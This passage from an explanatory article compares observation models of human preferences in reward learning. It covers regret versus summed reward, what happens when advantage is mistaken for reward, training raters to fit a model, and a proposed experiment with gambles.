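The regret model also did better in simulations where each model learned from preferences it had generated itself, so both were correct by construction. With 30 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving in 83 of 100 random tasks, compared with 73 for the summed-reward model. So some of the regret model's advantage comes from how much its preferences reveal about the reward, and would remain even if both models described people equally well.

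Wrongly assuming the regret model also seemed to do more harm than wrongly assuming the summed-reward model. The summed-reward model did better on preferences generated by regret than the regret model did on preferences generated by summed reward.

The model with three separate weights predicted people best, but it may not have recovered a better reward than the regret model did. Knox and colleagues report that in further tests on the human data, the regret model matched or outperformed "both other preference models", which probably include the three-weight model, though the wording is ambiguous. A learner using the three-weight model has to estimate the weights as well as the reward from the same preferences.

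When the researchers tried the inferred rewards on 100 new maps, the difference between regret and summed reward was no longer statistically significant. New maps are an important test because a reward is useful mainly for deciding what to do in situations people haven't judged.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people compare options by regret but the learner assumes they compare summed reward. The learner then mistakes each action's advantage, which is how far it falls short of the best available action, for its reward. In a route-finding task, this may do no harm while the map stays the same, since the best actions still score highest. But if a road closes, the best route changes and the old advantages are wrong, while a reward of −1 per step would still be right.

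The study's participants were also expressing a goal they had just been taught, and the researchers removed nearly two-thirds of the people they recruited. The experiment therefore shows how well a learner can recover a taught goal from people who understood it. People's own values may be less definite, and an answer that looks like a misunderstanding may then be a real preference.

### Changing the people instead of the model

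Another way to reduce the mismatch is to teach people to answer as the observation model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways of doing this:

- showing people the information that the chosen model uses
- training them to follow the model
- changing the wording of the question

The first experiment shows only that the idea can work, because the researchers must already know the reward. Changing the wording brought answers closer to the chosen model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. According to the paper, language models usually learn from judgments of single-step decisions, for which such observation models are effectively the same.

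Chan and colleagues suggest training people to be short-sighted when they demonstrate a task, because their behaviour would then reveal more about the reward. They had not tried this with real people.

### What a test with gambles would need

None of these experiments used a large set of gambles like Choices13k. Researchers could fit expected utility, prospect theory and the mixture of theories to the same choices and compare the resulting utility functions. This would show how much the inferred values depend on the model, but not which function is right, because the data don't include people's true utilities.

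In an experiment like the one by Knox and colleagues, researchers could teach participants that points are worth progressively less, according to a fixed schedule, and have them choose between gambles that pay in points. The researchers could then check which observation model recovers the schedule from their choices. But participants might bring their own caution about money into the task, and the researchers would have to decide whether to count that caution as an error.
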